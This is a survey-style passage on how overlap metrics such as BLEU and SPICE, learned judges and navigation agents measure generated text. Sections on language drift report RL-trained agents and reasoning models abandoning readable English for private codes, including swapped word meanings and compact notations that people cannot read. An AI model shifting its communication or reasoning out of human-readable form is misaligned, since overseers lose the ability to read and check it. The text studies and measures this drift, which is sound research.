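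None of the overlap metrics helped much in judging single sets of directions. Over 3,900 texts, the interval for the correlation with success was −0.04 to 0.00 for BLEU and 0.00 to 0.04 for SPICE. SPICE ranked whole systems reasonably well but was almost useless for deciding which of two texts to give a visitor, because its scores for individual texts vary too much.

### Scoring the text against the route

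A reference text is only one possible description of a route. Zhao and colleagues trained a metric, which they call a compatibility model, that compares the new text with the route itself, so nobody has to write a reference for the route being scored. One neural network turns the directions into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the route, using the photographs along it and the direction of each move. The score S is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is high when the lists, treated as vectors, point the same way.

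During training, the model receives a batch of texts and routes that belong together, and a contrastive loss rewards it for matching them up. For text i, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(S_ii ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(S_ij ÷ T) ]

where S_ii is its score with its own route, the sum runs over all the routes in the batch, and T is a learned scale. The loss is small only when the text scores much higher with its own route than with the others. A similar term does the same for each route.

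Wrong routes picked at random are usually easy to reject, so the researchers added wrong examples that were closer to correct. They damaged texts in the three ways used in the walking trial, and they altered routes by reversing them, replacing one viewpoint, or keeping only the first or last two viewpoints and choosing the rest at random. For more correct examples, they translated the R2R directions into ten other languages and back. To keep only real paraphrases, they discarded results with a BLEU score against the original below 0.25 or above 0.7. This is a sensible use of BLEU, which here measures how much the wording changed.

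The researchers tested how well the model could tell good directions from bad ones. Given one of each, it scored the good one higher 73.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for an earlier model and 50% for guessing. Part of that margin may come from the model recognising human writing, since the researchers counted all of R2R's original directions as good without testing them.

The other option is to have a trained navigation agent follow the text and score the text by how well the agent does. Zhao and colleagues trained three agents from different random starting points and averaged their results. The table gives the intervals for τ, the rank correlation with people's success on single texts.

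| Metric | All texts | Only the networks' texts |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.04 to 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.02 |
| SPICE | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.07 to 0.12 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| One agent, path efficiency | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Three agents, path efficiency | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| Compatibility model | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.27 |

Both methods beat word overlap by a wide margin, but they are still weak. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.25 means ordering about 62 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with 50 by guessing.

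The three agents and the compatibility model also failed to rank the nine systems reliably by success, which SPICE did well. Their intervals were −0.33 to 0.39 and −0.17 to 0.50, respectively. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar styles, since the agents and the model had learned from R2R's directions, which were very different from Crafty's templates and the new writers' longer texts. Like BLEU, a learned judge can therefore favor the style of the collection it is based on. The paper recommends SPICE for choosing between systems when references exist, and the compatibility model for everything else.

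The researchers also used the compatibility model to rank about 170,000 of Speaker-Follower's synthetic directions for use as training data. Agents trained on the best-ranked directions navigated better than agents trained on random samples of the same size.

### What an arrival costs the walker

People can reach a goal despite poor directions by looking around and trying again, so a success rate alone makes bad directions look better than they are. Zhao and colleagues therefore recorded how much of the surrounding view each walker looked at. At the starting point, walkers looked at 35.8% of the view with human directions, 40.6% when the direction words were wrong, and 43.0% with directions generated by the Speaker-Follower model.

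Walking time is harder to interpret. Walkers using the two networks' directions finished about 12 seconds sooner than those using human ones, but those directions were less than half as long, and some walkers may have given up. The damaged human directions are a fairer comparison because their length hardly changed. Walkers took 53.9 seconds with the originals, 61.0 with swapped direction words and 62.7 with swapped objects.

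The walkers didn't learn to correct for the errors, unlike the maze receiver, which adapted to its partner's odd phrases. Their performance stayed flat throughout the trial, including on the damaged texts. They couldn't tell which texts were damaged, and the swaps were random, so they had no consistent pattern to learn.

### Better landmarks and a lower BLEU score

Later in 2021, *Less is More* by Wang, Montgomery and colleagues, also at Google, presented Marky, a system whose directions came close to human quality on R2R's routes. Earlier generators used the whole panorama at each step and often mentioned objects that weren't there. Marky first picks out a few landmarks that a person would be likely to mention, then writes directions around them.

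It was trained on Room-across-Room (RxR), a dataset with longer routes, for which people spoke their directions while moving through the building. The recordings show roughly what each speaker was looking at when saying each word. The researchers extracted 971,000 landmark phrases in English, Hindi and Telugu from these recordings and matched them to parts of the photographs.

In about 20,000 attempts by 70 people, walkers on R2R's routes succeeded 70.8% of the time with Marky's directions and 74.9% with human ones. With Speaker-Follower's directions they succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 35.8% in the earlier trial on the same number of routes in new buildings, so success rates can vary by a few points depending on who is walking. Marky's directions were longer than the human ones (58 words against 26) and took longer to follow (70 seconds against 52). On RxR's harder routes, the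 gap in success between Marky's directions and human ones was much wider. The table also gives BLEU scores and the success rates of a trained agent that followed the same kinds of directions.

| Directions for RxR routes | BLEU | People's success | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marky, no landmarks beyond the view ahead | 6.2 | 53.3% | 53.6% |
| Marky, landmarks it detected itself | 5.8 | 61.5% | 55.7% |
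| Marky, landmarks taken from the human directions | 13.4 | 63.3% | 56.4% |
| Human | – | 78.4% | 56.5% |

When Marky chose its own landmarks instead of using the human writer's, BLEU fell by more than half, while people's success rate fell by less than two points. A walker can turn at the sofa as well as at the bookcase, but BLEU counts only the landmark named in the reference as a match. The version without landmarks scored slightly higher on BLEU than the full system, but people's success rate with it was eight points lower.

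SPICE was less reliable here than in the earlier trial. It scored the version without landmarks below an older kind of network retrained on RxR (10.0 against 13.0), but on R2R's routes people did better with the version without landmarks (64.9% against 57.8%). Wang and colleagues called the automatic scores "completely inconsistent" with their human trials and advised using them only to compare similar models, though they had used BLEU and CIDEr to decide how many landmarks Marky should mention.

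Evaluation practice has changed only partly since then. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) still judges its directions by BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, like earlier work, and uses agents to test their value as training data. *NavComposer* (2025) scores directions by how well they match the route and whether they name the right actions, scenes and objects. It uses BLEU to compare the generated sentences with each other, so a high score is a sign of repetitive writing. *Goal-oriented Navigation Instruction Generation with Tour Video Priors* (2026) adds a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers include altered directions and landmarks. This checks directly for errors like "left" for "right", though a model that can recognise the right directions may not be able to write them.

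*GIST* (2026) uses a language model to score directions on five criteria, including clear left and right turns and a definite stopping point. It criticizes evaluating directions with agents as well as by word overlap, because an agent's success does not directly measure quality for human users.

### Whether an agent can stand in for a person

Most recent studies nevertheless use agents, because they are far cheaper than people. In the Marky results, the agent ranked the four kinds of directions in the same order as people did. But it succeeded almost equally often with Marky's directions and with human ones (55.7% and 56.5%), while people's success rates with the two differed by 17 points. An agent that fails more than 40% of the time even with good directions can't show improvements beyond its own ability to follow them.

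*GoViG* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports both BLEU scores and agents' success rates. Its system writes directions from a few views at the start and a picture of the goal, with no map and no photographs of the route. It predicts what the walker would see along the way and bases the directions on these predictions. The better of the system's two versions scored 0.32 on BLEU, compared with 0.09 for Gemini 3.0 and Claude 4 Opus. The agent ETPNav reached the goal 34% of the time with that version's directions, 26% to 27% with those of the two general models, and 36% with human directions.

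Across the ten systems in both tests, the rank correlation between BLEU and this agent's success is 0.97, calculated from the published figures. Human ratings agreed with BLEU only in part. Wu and colleagues had 21 people rate how well directions matched their routes, on a scale from 1 to 6. C-Instructor, an earlier system retrained for this task, had a much higher BLEU score than the general language models, and both of the agents in the study did better with its directions. But people rated it lower, at 3.08, than GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting (3.76), Gemini 3.0 (3.54) or Claude 4 Opus (3.41). One possible reason is that agents of this kind learn from the same collections that supply the references, so both BLEU and agent success favour familiar phrasing. The people who rated the directions did not try to follow them.

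In August 2026, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) published *VTInstructor*, which draws the route onto the video frames before a model describes it. An agent called CorrectNav, which did not learn during the test, followed directions from VTInstructor and 12 general-purpose models. BLEU was a poorer guide here. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.084, but the agent succeeded 45.5% of the time with Grok's directions and 21.7% with Claude's. Across the 12 general-purpose models, BLEU has a rank correlation of 0.44 with the agent's success and SPICE has one of 0.92, again from the published figures. SPICE's advantage in the 2021 walking trial thus appears here too, with a machine following the directions and much newer models writing them.

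VTInstructor had the highest BLEU score, 0.320, and the highest success rate, 63.3%, slightly above the 61.6% for human directions. Yang and colleagues point out that results from a single agent cannot establish that VTInstructor's directions are better than human ones. In the last stage of training, they rewarded the model for its scores on BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, because running an agent for every candidate text would have taken too much computation. This raised BLEU from 0.308 to 0.320. They measured the agent's success only for the finished system, so it isn't clear whether the extra overlap made the directions easier to follow. They suggest adding an agent's successes and failures to the reward in future.

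The human evaluation in this study again used ratings. Three people looked at selected frames from 50 video tours of real buildings and judged whether a newcomer could reproduce each route from the directions. VTInstructor averaged 4.35 out of 5 and GPT-5.4 averaged 2.29.

*GROKE* (Shami, Dey and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct text-by-text comparison of an agent with people. Its agent, the language model Gemini 3 Pro, follows outdoor directions on a street map without photographs. This removes one source of error, since an agent that fails to recognise a stucco wall makes clear directions look bad, but it also prevents the agent from using directions such as "turn left at the house with the red door". Over two sets of 700 human-written directions, the agent reached the goal 66.4% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 86% and 84% for people walking the same routes in a street-level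 simulation. An agent that chose at random at every junction reached it 4% to 6% of the time.

For 100 of these directions, Shami and colleagues asked people to say whether each could be followed. People accepted 86 and the agent completed 74, with a correlation of 0.29 between the two. The researchers describe this as significant alignment, and it is unlikely to be chance, but the three figures together imply how the cases divide:

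| | Agent reached the goal | Agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| People judged the directions usable | 68 | 18 |
| People judged them unusable | 6 | 8 |

The agent failed more often on directions that people rejected (8 of 14) than on those they accepted (18 of 86). But about seven in ten of its failures were on directions that people considered usable, so using it to filter out bad directions would mostly remove good ones.

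## Agents whose English drifts while their task score rises

People who follow walking directions take the words in their ordinary sense, but two agents that learn together from a shared reward can abandon that sense. Their messages may move away from English while their results improve, which researchers call language drift. Overlap metrics are most useful in this case, because comparing the messages with ordinary English helps show whether anyone outside the pair could understand them.

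### Why a reward for results does not preserve English

A model that learns by imitating human sentences is penalised for unusual wording, but agents rewarded for results earn the same amount for any message that leads the receiver to the right action. If the sender starts using "punk" for "child" and the receiver adjusts, as the retrained maze receiver did to its partner's odd phrases, their reward stays the same. The agents also earn nothing for including words that English grammar requires but the receiver can do without.

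*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes several forms of drift. In structural drift, the agent drops grammar, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words change meaning. In functional drift, the agent's words no longer match its actions, as when it agrees to one deal and then makes a different trade.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a version of the argument. They study the reasoning that a single language model writes before it answers, not messages between agents. But the reasoning, like a message, comes between the question and the result that earns the reward. They define drift as

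drift = average over prompts x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here P gives the probability that people would write each text and answer, and π gives the model's probability. KL divergence is 0 when the two are identical, and it grows without limit as the model becomes less likely to write what people write. The expected reward is the probability of the right answer, summed over every text that could come before it, so moving probability from readable texts to unreadable ones doesn't change the reward as long as the answers stay right. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on such a reward puts no upper limit on drift. Training the model to imitate a fixed collection of texts does set a limit, because the model can't move far from the collection without imitating it less well.

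The proof concerns what such training permits, and drift in practice could be small. A 2019 experiment measured it in two small translation networks.

### Translating French into German through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained two agents to translate together. Agent A reads a French sentence and writes an English message, and Agent B reads only the English and writes German. The sentences came from a collection of 30,000 pictures, each captioned in French, English and German, so the researchers could compare every English message with a human caption of the same picture, although the agents never saw the English captions in training.

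Both agents had first learned to translate separately, from transcripts of talks, so the messages started out as English. Joint training then used the reward

R = log p_B(German caption | English message)

Agent A's reward for a message is the logarithm of the probability that agent B gives to the human German caption after reading it. The reward is 0 if B is certain of the caption and becomes more negative as B finds the caption less likely. A learned by trial and error, with a method that makes a message more likely if its reward was higher than expected. B learned by ordinary supervised training to predict the German caption from A's message.

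Nothing rewarded A for stopping, so it tended to repeat the same word until its messages became very long. The extra words alone would have lowered BLEU, so Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of its French source.

They also tried adding two terms to the reward. The first was a language model's log-probability for the English message, which favours sentences that look like ordinary English. This model was trained on encyclopedia text and two sets of picture captions. The second term came from a program that matches captions to pictures, and it favoured messages that fit the picture being described. The table gives BLEU scores on the 100-point scale, and each row for joint training is an average of three runs.

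| Training | BLEU of the English | BLEU of the German |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Agent A frozen, agent B trained further | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Joint training, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Joint training, with pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Joint training, with language model | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Joint training, with both | 24.75 | 28.08 |
| One network, French straight to German | – | 30.73 |

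With the task reward alone, the German improved by about 8 points and the English lost about 15. Most of the German gain didn't depend on the drift. When A was frozen, the English stayed the same, but B still gained 6 points by adapting to captions after training on talks. Changing the English added only about 2 points. The pairs with constraints did better on both scores than the pair without them, so in this game success didn't require drift. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the range of codes the agents had to search.

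The German score is also a BLEU score, and no one used the German for anything. "Task success" in this game means closeness to a human caption, which is a weaker kind of success than reaching the right room.

The pair had learned to do without some English words. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then "table" five more times. The word "man" is missing, yet B's German correctly describes an older man looking at the table, though it gives him a black shirt instead of a jacket. Function words disappeared most. When a human English reference contained "to", the agent trained on the task reward alone wrote it 22% of the time, compared with 62% for the agent with both constraints. For nouns, the figures were 38% and 43%. This difference fits a code that keeps the content and drops what B can fill in.

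One agent wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test-set captions whose human English version contained "child". Its partner, B, correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for "child". Nothing in the first agent's training data linked "punk" to "child", so the pair must have settled on the meaning during joint training.

The language model alone didn't prevent all of this drift. A's messages scored better as English under a second language model than those of the agent with both constraints, but their BLEU score was lower. A had learned to add quotation marks after its sentences, because they are common in the text that language models learn from. Lee and colleagues illustrate the weakness with an invented example, in which a sender that has to report two elephants and a lion writes "democracy is a political system". The sentence is perfect English, so a language model would give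 it a good score, but BLEU would give it 0 because it shares no words with the reference, a caption of the same picture.

### A student that imitates its drifted teacher

Pictures and extra rewards are not available for every task. Lu and colleagues proposed seeded iterated learning, which needs neither. It borrows from experiments on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Learners who get only a limited number of examples tend to pick up regular patterns and lose irregular ones.

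For the translation game the method works as follows.

1. Copy the two pretrained agents. These copies are the students.
2. Copy the students to make teachers, and train the teachers together on the task reward for 4,000 steps. Their English may drift during this step.
3. Have the teacher that writes English produce messages for a set of French captions.
4. Train the student that writes English to imitate those messages, but only for 200 steps.
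5. Keep that student fixed and train the student that writes German on its messages for 300 steps.
6. Return to step 2 with the new students, and repeat until the task score stops improving.

The short imitation is meant to pass on what helps the task but not the teacher's oddities. In most rounds, a language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. A smaller experiment, with 25 code words for the properties of objects, also supports this explanation. When students copied the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of just its chosen messages, longer imitation led to more drift.

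Each new student continues from the previous one. Lu and colleagues tried restarting from the original pretrained model each time, but the task score soon stopped rising. Starting from an untrained network would have discarded English.

They compared their method with supervised self-play, which mixes the task reward with continued practice on the original human translations, using a weight to set how much the practice counts. They trained every version five times. Besides the two BLEU scores, they measured how often a program that took no part in training could use each English message to pick the right picture out of 20. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

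| Training | BLEU of the German | BLEU of the English | Right picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training only | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Task reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Task reward only, message length capped | 26.94 | 23.41 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
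| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning had the best German score, and its English score was the same as before joint training. In supervised self-play, a heavy weight protected the English but lowered the German score by almost 3 points, while a light weight let the English drift. With a weight of 1, supervised self-play came within a point of seeded iterated learning's German score and did slightly better on English.

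The pressure to drift remained. When the researchers stopped the imitation after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training on the task reward alone, the English score began to fall sharply each time while the German score kept rising. The English was also not good to begin with. To describe a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the pretrained agent wrote "a man named after a rock man", and the agent trained by seeded iterated learning wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

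Later that year, some of the same researchers reported weaknesses in both methods. According to *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), supervised self-play can collapse late in training, while agents trained with seeded iterated learning assign lower probability to real human sentences. They combined the two methods to address these problems.

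### What a fall in the English score means

The picture-matching program was an outsider that had never adapted to the agents, so its results can be compared with BLEU. Across the seven versions in the table, the rank correlation, calculated from the published figures, is 0.93 between the English BLEU score and the program's success, and −0.14 between the English and German BLEU scores. In this game, then, the English BLEU score was closely related to how well an outsider could use the messages but almost unrelated to how well the partner used them.

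The program is a rough stand-in for a person, and it found the right picture only about a fifth of the time even before any drift. Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose the better of two English captions. When shown the French, people preferred the output of seeded iterated learning to that of the agent trained on the task reward alone 88% of the time, and they always preferred the human caption to the drifted one. They had no statistically reliable preference among the pretrained agent, supervised self-play and seeded iterated learning, whose BLEU scores were also almost equal. The study collected opinions, as the first tests of BLEU did, and both the opinions and the BLEU scores showed the large gap between English and a drifted code.

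BLEU worked better here than it did for walking directions partly because the comparison was easier. Each message had a reference with the same content, and the researchers compared versions of one small network that had all started from the same English. Callison-Burch and colleagues had recommended using BLEU this way, to track changes to a single system.

Even so, the size of a fall can mislead. One of the drifted messages was "men wearing blue uniforms sitting in a bus" followed by seven full stops, where the human caption had "men wearing blue uniforms sit on a bus". Counting each full stop as a word, the message scores 0.24. With a single full stop it would score 0.43, though a person would understand both equally well. Padding of this kind probably explains much of the drop from 29 to 14.5 in the table, because capping the length raised the score to 23.4 and barely changed the German.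 (The pretrained agent said the uniforms were black. That caption scores 0, or 0.21 with smoothing, so BLEU preferred the drifted message here, and rightly.)

BLEU can also miss drift that changes a message's meaning, which is a more serious error. If agents change only their word for "child" and write "a punk sitting on a rock formation" where the reference has "a child", the message scores 0.64. "A kid sitting on a rock formation", which any English speaker would understand, gets the same score because BLEU counts one wrong word in each. Over a whole test set the change would hardly affect the score, since "child" occurred in only 35 of roughly 1,000 captions. A pair of agents could swap the meanings of a few important words and keep a high BLEU score while writing fluent English that misleads everyone else.

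Meaning can drift even when the wording doesn't change. The agents of Lazaridou and colleagues, for example, attached private meanings to human captions. Finding such changes requires a test of meaning, such as the one in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), where agents see the same events and report whether a term applies. The protocol certifies a term only if their disagreement stays below a set bound, and it repeats the test later in case the meaning has drifted. Restricting agents to certified terms reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. Two agents that both used "punk" for "child" would agree perfectly, so an outsider would have to take part in the test to reveal the drift.

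### Keeping messages close to a language model's sentences

In many team games, agents send each other lists of numbers instead of words and learn to interpret them through the reward. In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to tie such messages to English so that the agents could work with partners they had never met.

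They first had language-model agents play the same games through a text interface and recorded what each agent observed, what it did and what it told its teammates. This gave them a reference message for many combinations of observation and action. They then trained much smaller agents on the game's reward, with an additional loss:

L = Σ [1 − cos(c, h)]

The sum runs over agents and time steps, where c is the list of 256 numbers that the agent sends and h is an embedding (a list of numbers that represents content) of the reference message for the same situation. The cosine measures likeness, as in the compatibility model for walking directions, so the loss is smallest when the agent's message resembles what a language model would have generated.

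The researchers read each message by finding the reference sentence whose embedding was closest to it. A language model wrote these sentences, so they are always well formed, and BLEU between the retrieved sentence and the reference for the actual situation shows roughly whether the message led to a similar sentence, not whether the agent's English was grammatical. They report BLEU gains of 0.52 and 0.45 on two versions of a game in which agents hunt for prey on a grid, and 0.42 on a search-and-rescue game. But they did not calculate scores for agents trained without references, saying these would be at chance level. The sentences all come from one collection about one game, so, as with the maze phrasebook, one picked at random would probably score well above 0.

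In another test they withheld some prey locations from training. For prey at (1,3), a sample message read "Converging on prey location at (1,3)", and the average BLEU score for that location was 0.27. For prey at (1,1), the sample message wrongly gave the location as (1,0), yet the average score was higher, at 0.41. These are single samples set beside averages, but one wrong digit can send a teammate to the wrong place while barely changing the BLEU score.

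Li and colleagues tested their agents directly in a game with an unfamiliar partner. They teamed two of them with a language-model agent and counted the steps needed to finish, over 24 games for each combination. For comparison, they used agents that had learned their own code and agents that sent no messages.

| Team | Prey hunt, agents see nearby squares | Prey hunt, agents see only their own square | Search and rescue |
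|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with references, plus a language model | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Own code, plus a language model | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| No messages, plus a language model | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |
| All trained with references | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| All language models | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |

The agents trained with references needed fewer steps than the silent ones in all three games, and clearly fewer in the second and third. Against agents whose code the language model could not have understood, they were about two steps faster in the prey hunts and about three steps slower in search and rescue. Results varied so much within each game (the standard deviations were mostly between 5 and 11 steps) that none of these three differences is convincing. So the evidence that English-like messages helped with a new partner is modest. The partner was also always a language model, though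 the aim was to work with people.

When they played among themselves, the agents whose messages were held close to English matched or beat the other trained teams in most comparisons, perhaps because the references also taught them something about how to play. On a larger grid, both BLEU and team performance improved as the references covered more situations. BLEU rose from 0.224 when a quarter of the situations had references to 0.633 when all of them did.

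In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to describe what they observe in a human-defined language. These agents adapted better to new partners than agents that made up their own signals. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes a three-way conflict between performance, short messages and messages that people can understand. Its method compresses messages into symbols and then aligns the symbols with text from a language model.

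### Shorthand between language models

Language models start out fluent, but many people have now seen a mild form of drift in them. "Claudish" is a nickname for the dense English of coding agents, which a University of Waterloo *Q and A with the Experts* describes as surprisingly hard for readers who haven't spent much time with such agents. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge" but would score 0 on BLEU against that plain version.

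Shorthand can also arise when models have to be brief. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), one model described a picture so that another could find it among ten. The models had no extra training, only instructions. With up to 100 words, GPT-4o's receiver found the right flag 97% of the time. With one word it was right 78% of the time, and nearly half of the sender's words were new. Some, such as "Surfdog" for a photograph, are easy to guess, but others, such as "blorple" for a flag, are not. New words didn't always make a working code. Pixtral invented words for flags even more often (75% of the time), but its receiver was right only 9% of the time, which is about chance.

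The researchers then told GPT-4o to invent a concise language for each set of pictures. With messages of about ten characters, accuracy on flags was 89%, compared with 79% for ordinary English of that length. A receiver that did not know about the invented language did 10 to 15 percentage points worse on flags and 30 to 40 points worse on scenes of simple geometric shapes. The translation game produced the same gap between partner and stranger, and here the researchers measured it directly by changing who read the message.

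Closeness to human English may not matter much when the reader is a machine. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) compresses text into a form called BabelTele, which people can hardly read but models from other companies could interpret without special training. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, several models invent compact notations for reasoning and keep the ones that give correct answers with less text. A low BLEU score against human English would correctly indicate that people may struggle to read these notations, but not that models would.

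Language that drifts during training may be harder for other models to read. Sullivan and Koller trained copies of three small models on school mathematics problems, some to imitate worked solutions and others with a reward for correct answers. They then showed other language models more and more of each trained model's reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it had reached. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after training with the reward than after imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. Qwen's reasoning showed almost no difference, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop writing after giving an answer. The researchers think drift appears when a model has to discover something new to earn the reward.

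They also had copies trained in the same way, differing only in random choices made during training, read each other's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, copies that had learned from the reward understood each other less well than copies that had learned by imitation. Each copy seems to have drifted in its own direction, so even a model with the same training may have trouble following another's reasoning. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and after training on the reward Gemma solved only 12% of the problems and Llama 23%, so the results may not hold for large models.

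Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem is less worrying for readability than it sounds, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the text before them. By that measure, a model that always gives the most likely answer is infinitely far from people, who sometimes give other answers, even if it writes only ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote the same wrong reasoning that people write but then gave the right answer, its words would have changed meaning. There is also some practical support for a trade-off. They note that DeepSeek made the reasoning of its R1-Zero model more readable by penalising mixed languages, which reduced its performance somewhat. In the translation game, however, agents that kept closer to English also did better at the task.

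When agents pass each other copies of their internal state, as in some of the placebo experiments, there is no wording to compare with a reference, and bystanders can't read the exchange. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists readability to bystanders as one benefit of a shared language.

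## Language models that write a program together

When two agents write a program together, anyone can run the program to check it, however strange the agents' messages become. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of language models in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*. One model acted as a designer and the other as a programmer, and together they had to write a small game. The researchers also used BLEU and ROUGE to measure how much the two models' messages overlapped.

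### One working game from twelve pairs

The researchers told the designer to respond to the task with design suggestions, and the programmer to respond with C code without comments or explanations. The task was a single line, "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci", a reference to the sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A script passed messages back and forth for up to 10,000 rounds, a limit set that high to see which pairs would keep talking and when they would start to repeat themselves. The researchers made 12 pairs from seven open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, sometimes pairing a model with a copy of itself. They ran each pair twice, with similar results.

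The researchers ran the programs by hand to check whether they did what the task asked. Only one pair had a correct program from the first round to the last. Both of its members were copies of the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Three pairs started with a correct program but broke it, after 3, 21 and 69 rounds, and never fixed it. The other eight never had a correct program. If the researchers had stopped every conversation after the first round, four of the twelve pairs would have succeeded.

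The programmer produced the correct program in all four of those pairs. In most of the pairs that lost it, the designer led the conversation away by raising a related subject. The instructions may be part of the reason, since they kept the designer making suggestions and told neither model to stop once the program worked. Other conversations strayed further from the task. Some pairs switched to C++ or Python, three switched to Mandarin for a while, and two copies of Gemma 3 spent their last rounds saying goodbye to each other.

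### The partner's message as the reference

The earlier experiments used a reference text that somebody took as correct. Basu and colleagues instead compared each of the programmer's messages with the designer's previous message. BLEU measured how much of the programmer's text appeared in the designer's, and ROUGE measured how much of the designer's text appeared in the programmer's. Both scores therefore measure copying, regardless of the quality of the designer's message.

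A BLEU score of 1.0 means in practice that the programmer repeated the designer's message word for word. A programmer that wrote the code it was asked for would score close to 0 whenever the designer wrote in plain English, because a suggestion such as "ask the player for the next number and keep score" shares hardly any words with the C code that implements it.

The table shows four of the pairs. The last column gives the share of rounds with C code that compiled, meaning a standard program could translate it into a form the computer can run.

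| Designer and programmer | BLEU during the conversation | Repeated rounds | Correct program | Code compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1 | Flat at 1.0 | 7,655 | From first round to last | 3.29% |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Flat at 1.0 | 9,678 | Lost after 3 rounds | 45% to 77% |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3 | High but varying | 92 | Never | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.2 | High but varying | 92 | Never | 100% |

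The first two pairs had the same flat score but opposite results. Once two models only repeat each other, they keep whatever they have. The DeepSeek pair kept a working program for thousands of rounds, while the Qwen3 and DeepSeek pair went on repeating itself long after it had lost one. A flat score of 1.0 is a good sign that the conversation has stalled, but it doesn't show whether the models have a working program. In *What are you talking about*, a blog post by one of the study's authors, Staron (2026) calls high scores a "red flag" for this kind of echoing. Staron also writes that the successful pair put design discussion ahead of echoing, which is hard to reconcile with the 7,655 repeated rounds in the paper.

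Basu and colleagues interpret the high but varying scores of the other two pairs as a sign of healthy cooperation, with the programmer using the designer's ideas without copying them, but neither pair ever had a correct program. Much of the overlap may also come from the C language itself, since nearly every C program contains phrases such as `#include <stdio.h>` and `int main()`. A useful baseline would be the overlap between a programmer's message and a designer's message from a different conversation, much like the random phrases from the maze game's phrasebook.

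The compilation figures are misleading too. All the code from the two Qwen3 copies compiled, but none of it was the requested game. The DeepSeek pair's code compiled least often of the four because both models mostly wrote instructions for compiling and running the program instead of repeating the program.

The study tested twelve pairs on a single task and only one had lasting success, so it can't establish how BLEU relates to success in general. That pair was also the only one with a 70-billion-parameter model, so the model's size may explain the result as well as its way of reasoning does. The researchers leave that question to future work. They also note that a "game of Fibonacci" can take many forms, so whether a program is correct is partly a matter of judgment.

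### One sign changed, and no words shared

BLEU is more likely to reflect task success when the reference is a program known to work. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, a and b, and the first row of the table is the reference. Each symbol counts as a word in the scores.

| Program | BLEU | Returns the larger number? |
|---|---|---|
| `if a > b: return a`, next line `return b` | 1.00 | Yes |
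| `if a >= b: return a`, next line `return b` | 0.66 | Yes |
| `if a < b: return a`, next line `return b` | 0.66 | No |
| `return max(a, b)` | 0 (0.06 if smoothed) | Yes |

The second and third programs each differ from the reference in one comparison sign, so they get the same score. The change to `>=` keeps the program correct, because it only matters when the numbers are equal, and either answer is then right. The change to `<` makes the program return the smaller number. The last program always behaves like the reference but shares no pair of neighbouring symbols with it, so it scores 0.

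In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Their HumanEval set has 164 programming problems. Each describes a short Python function in words and comes with a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which run the function on chosen inputs and check the outputs.

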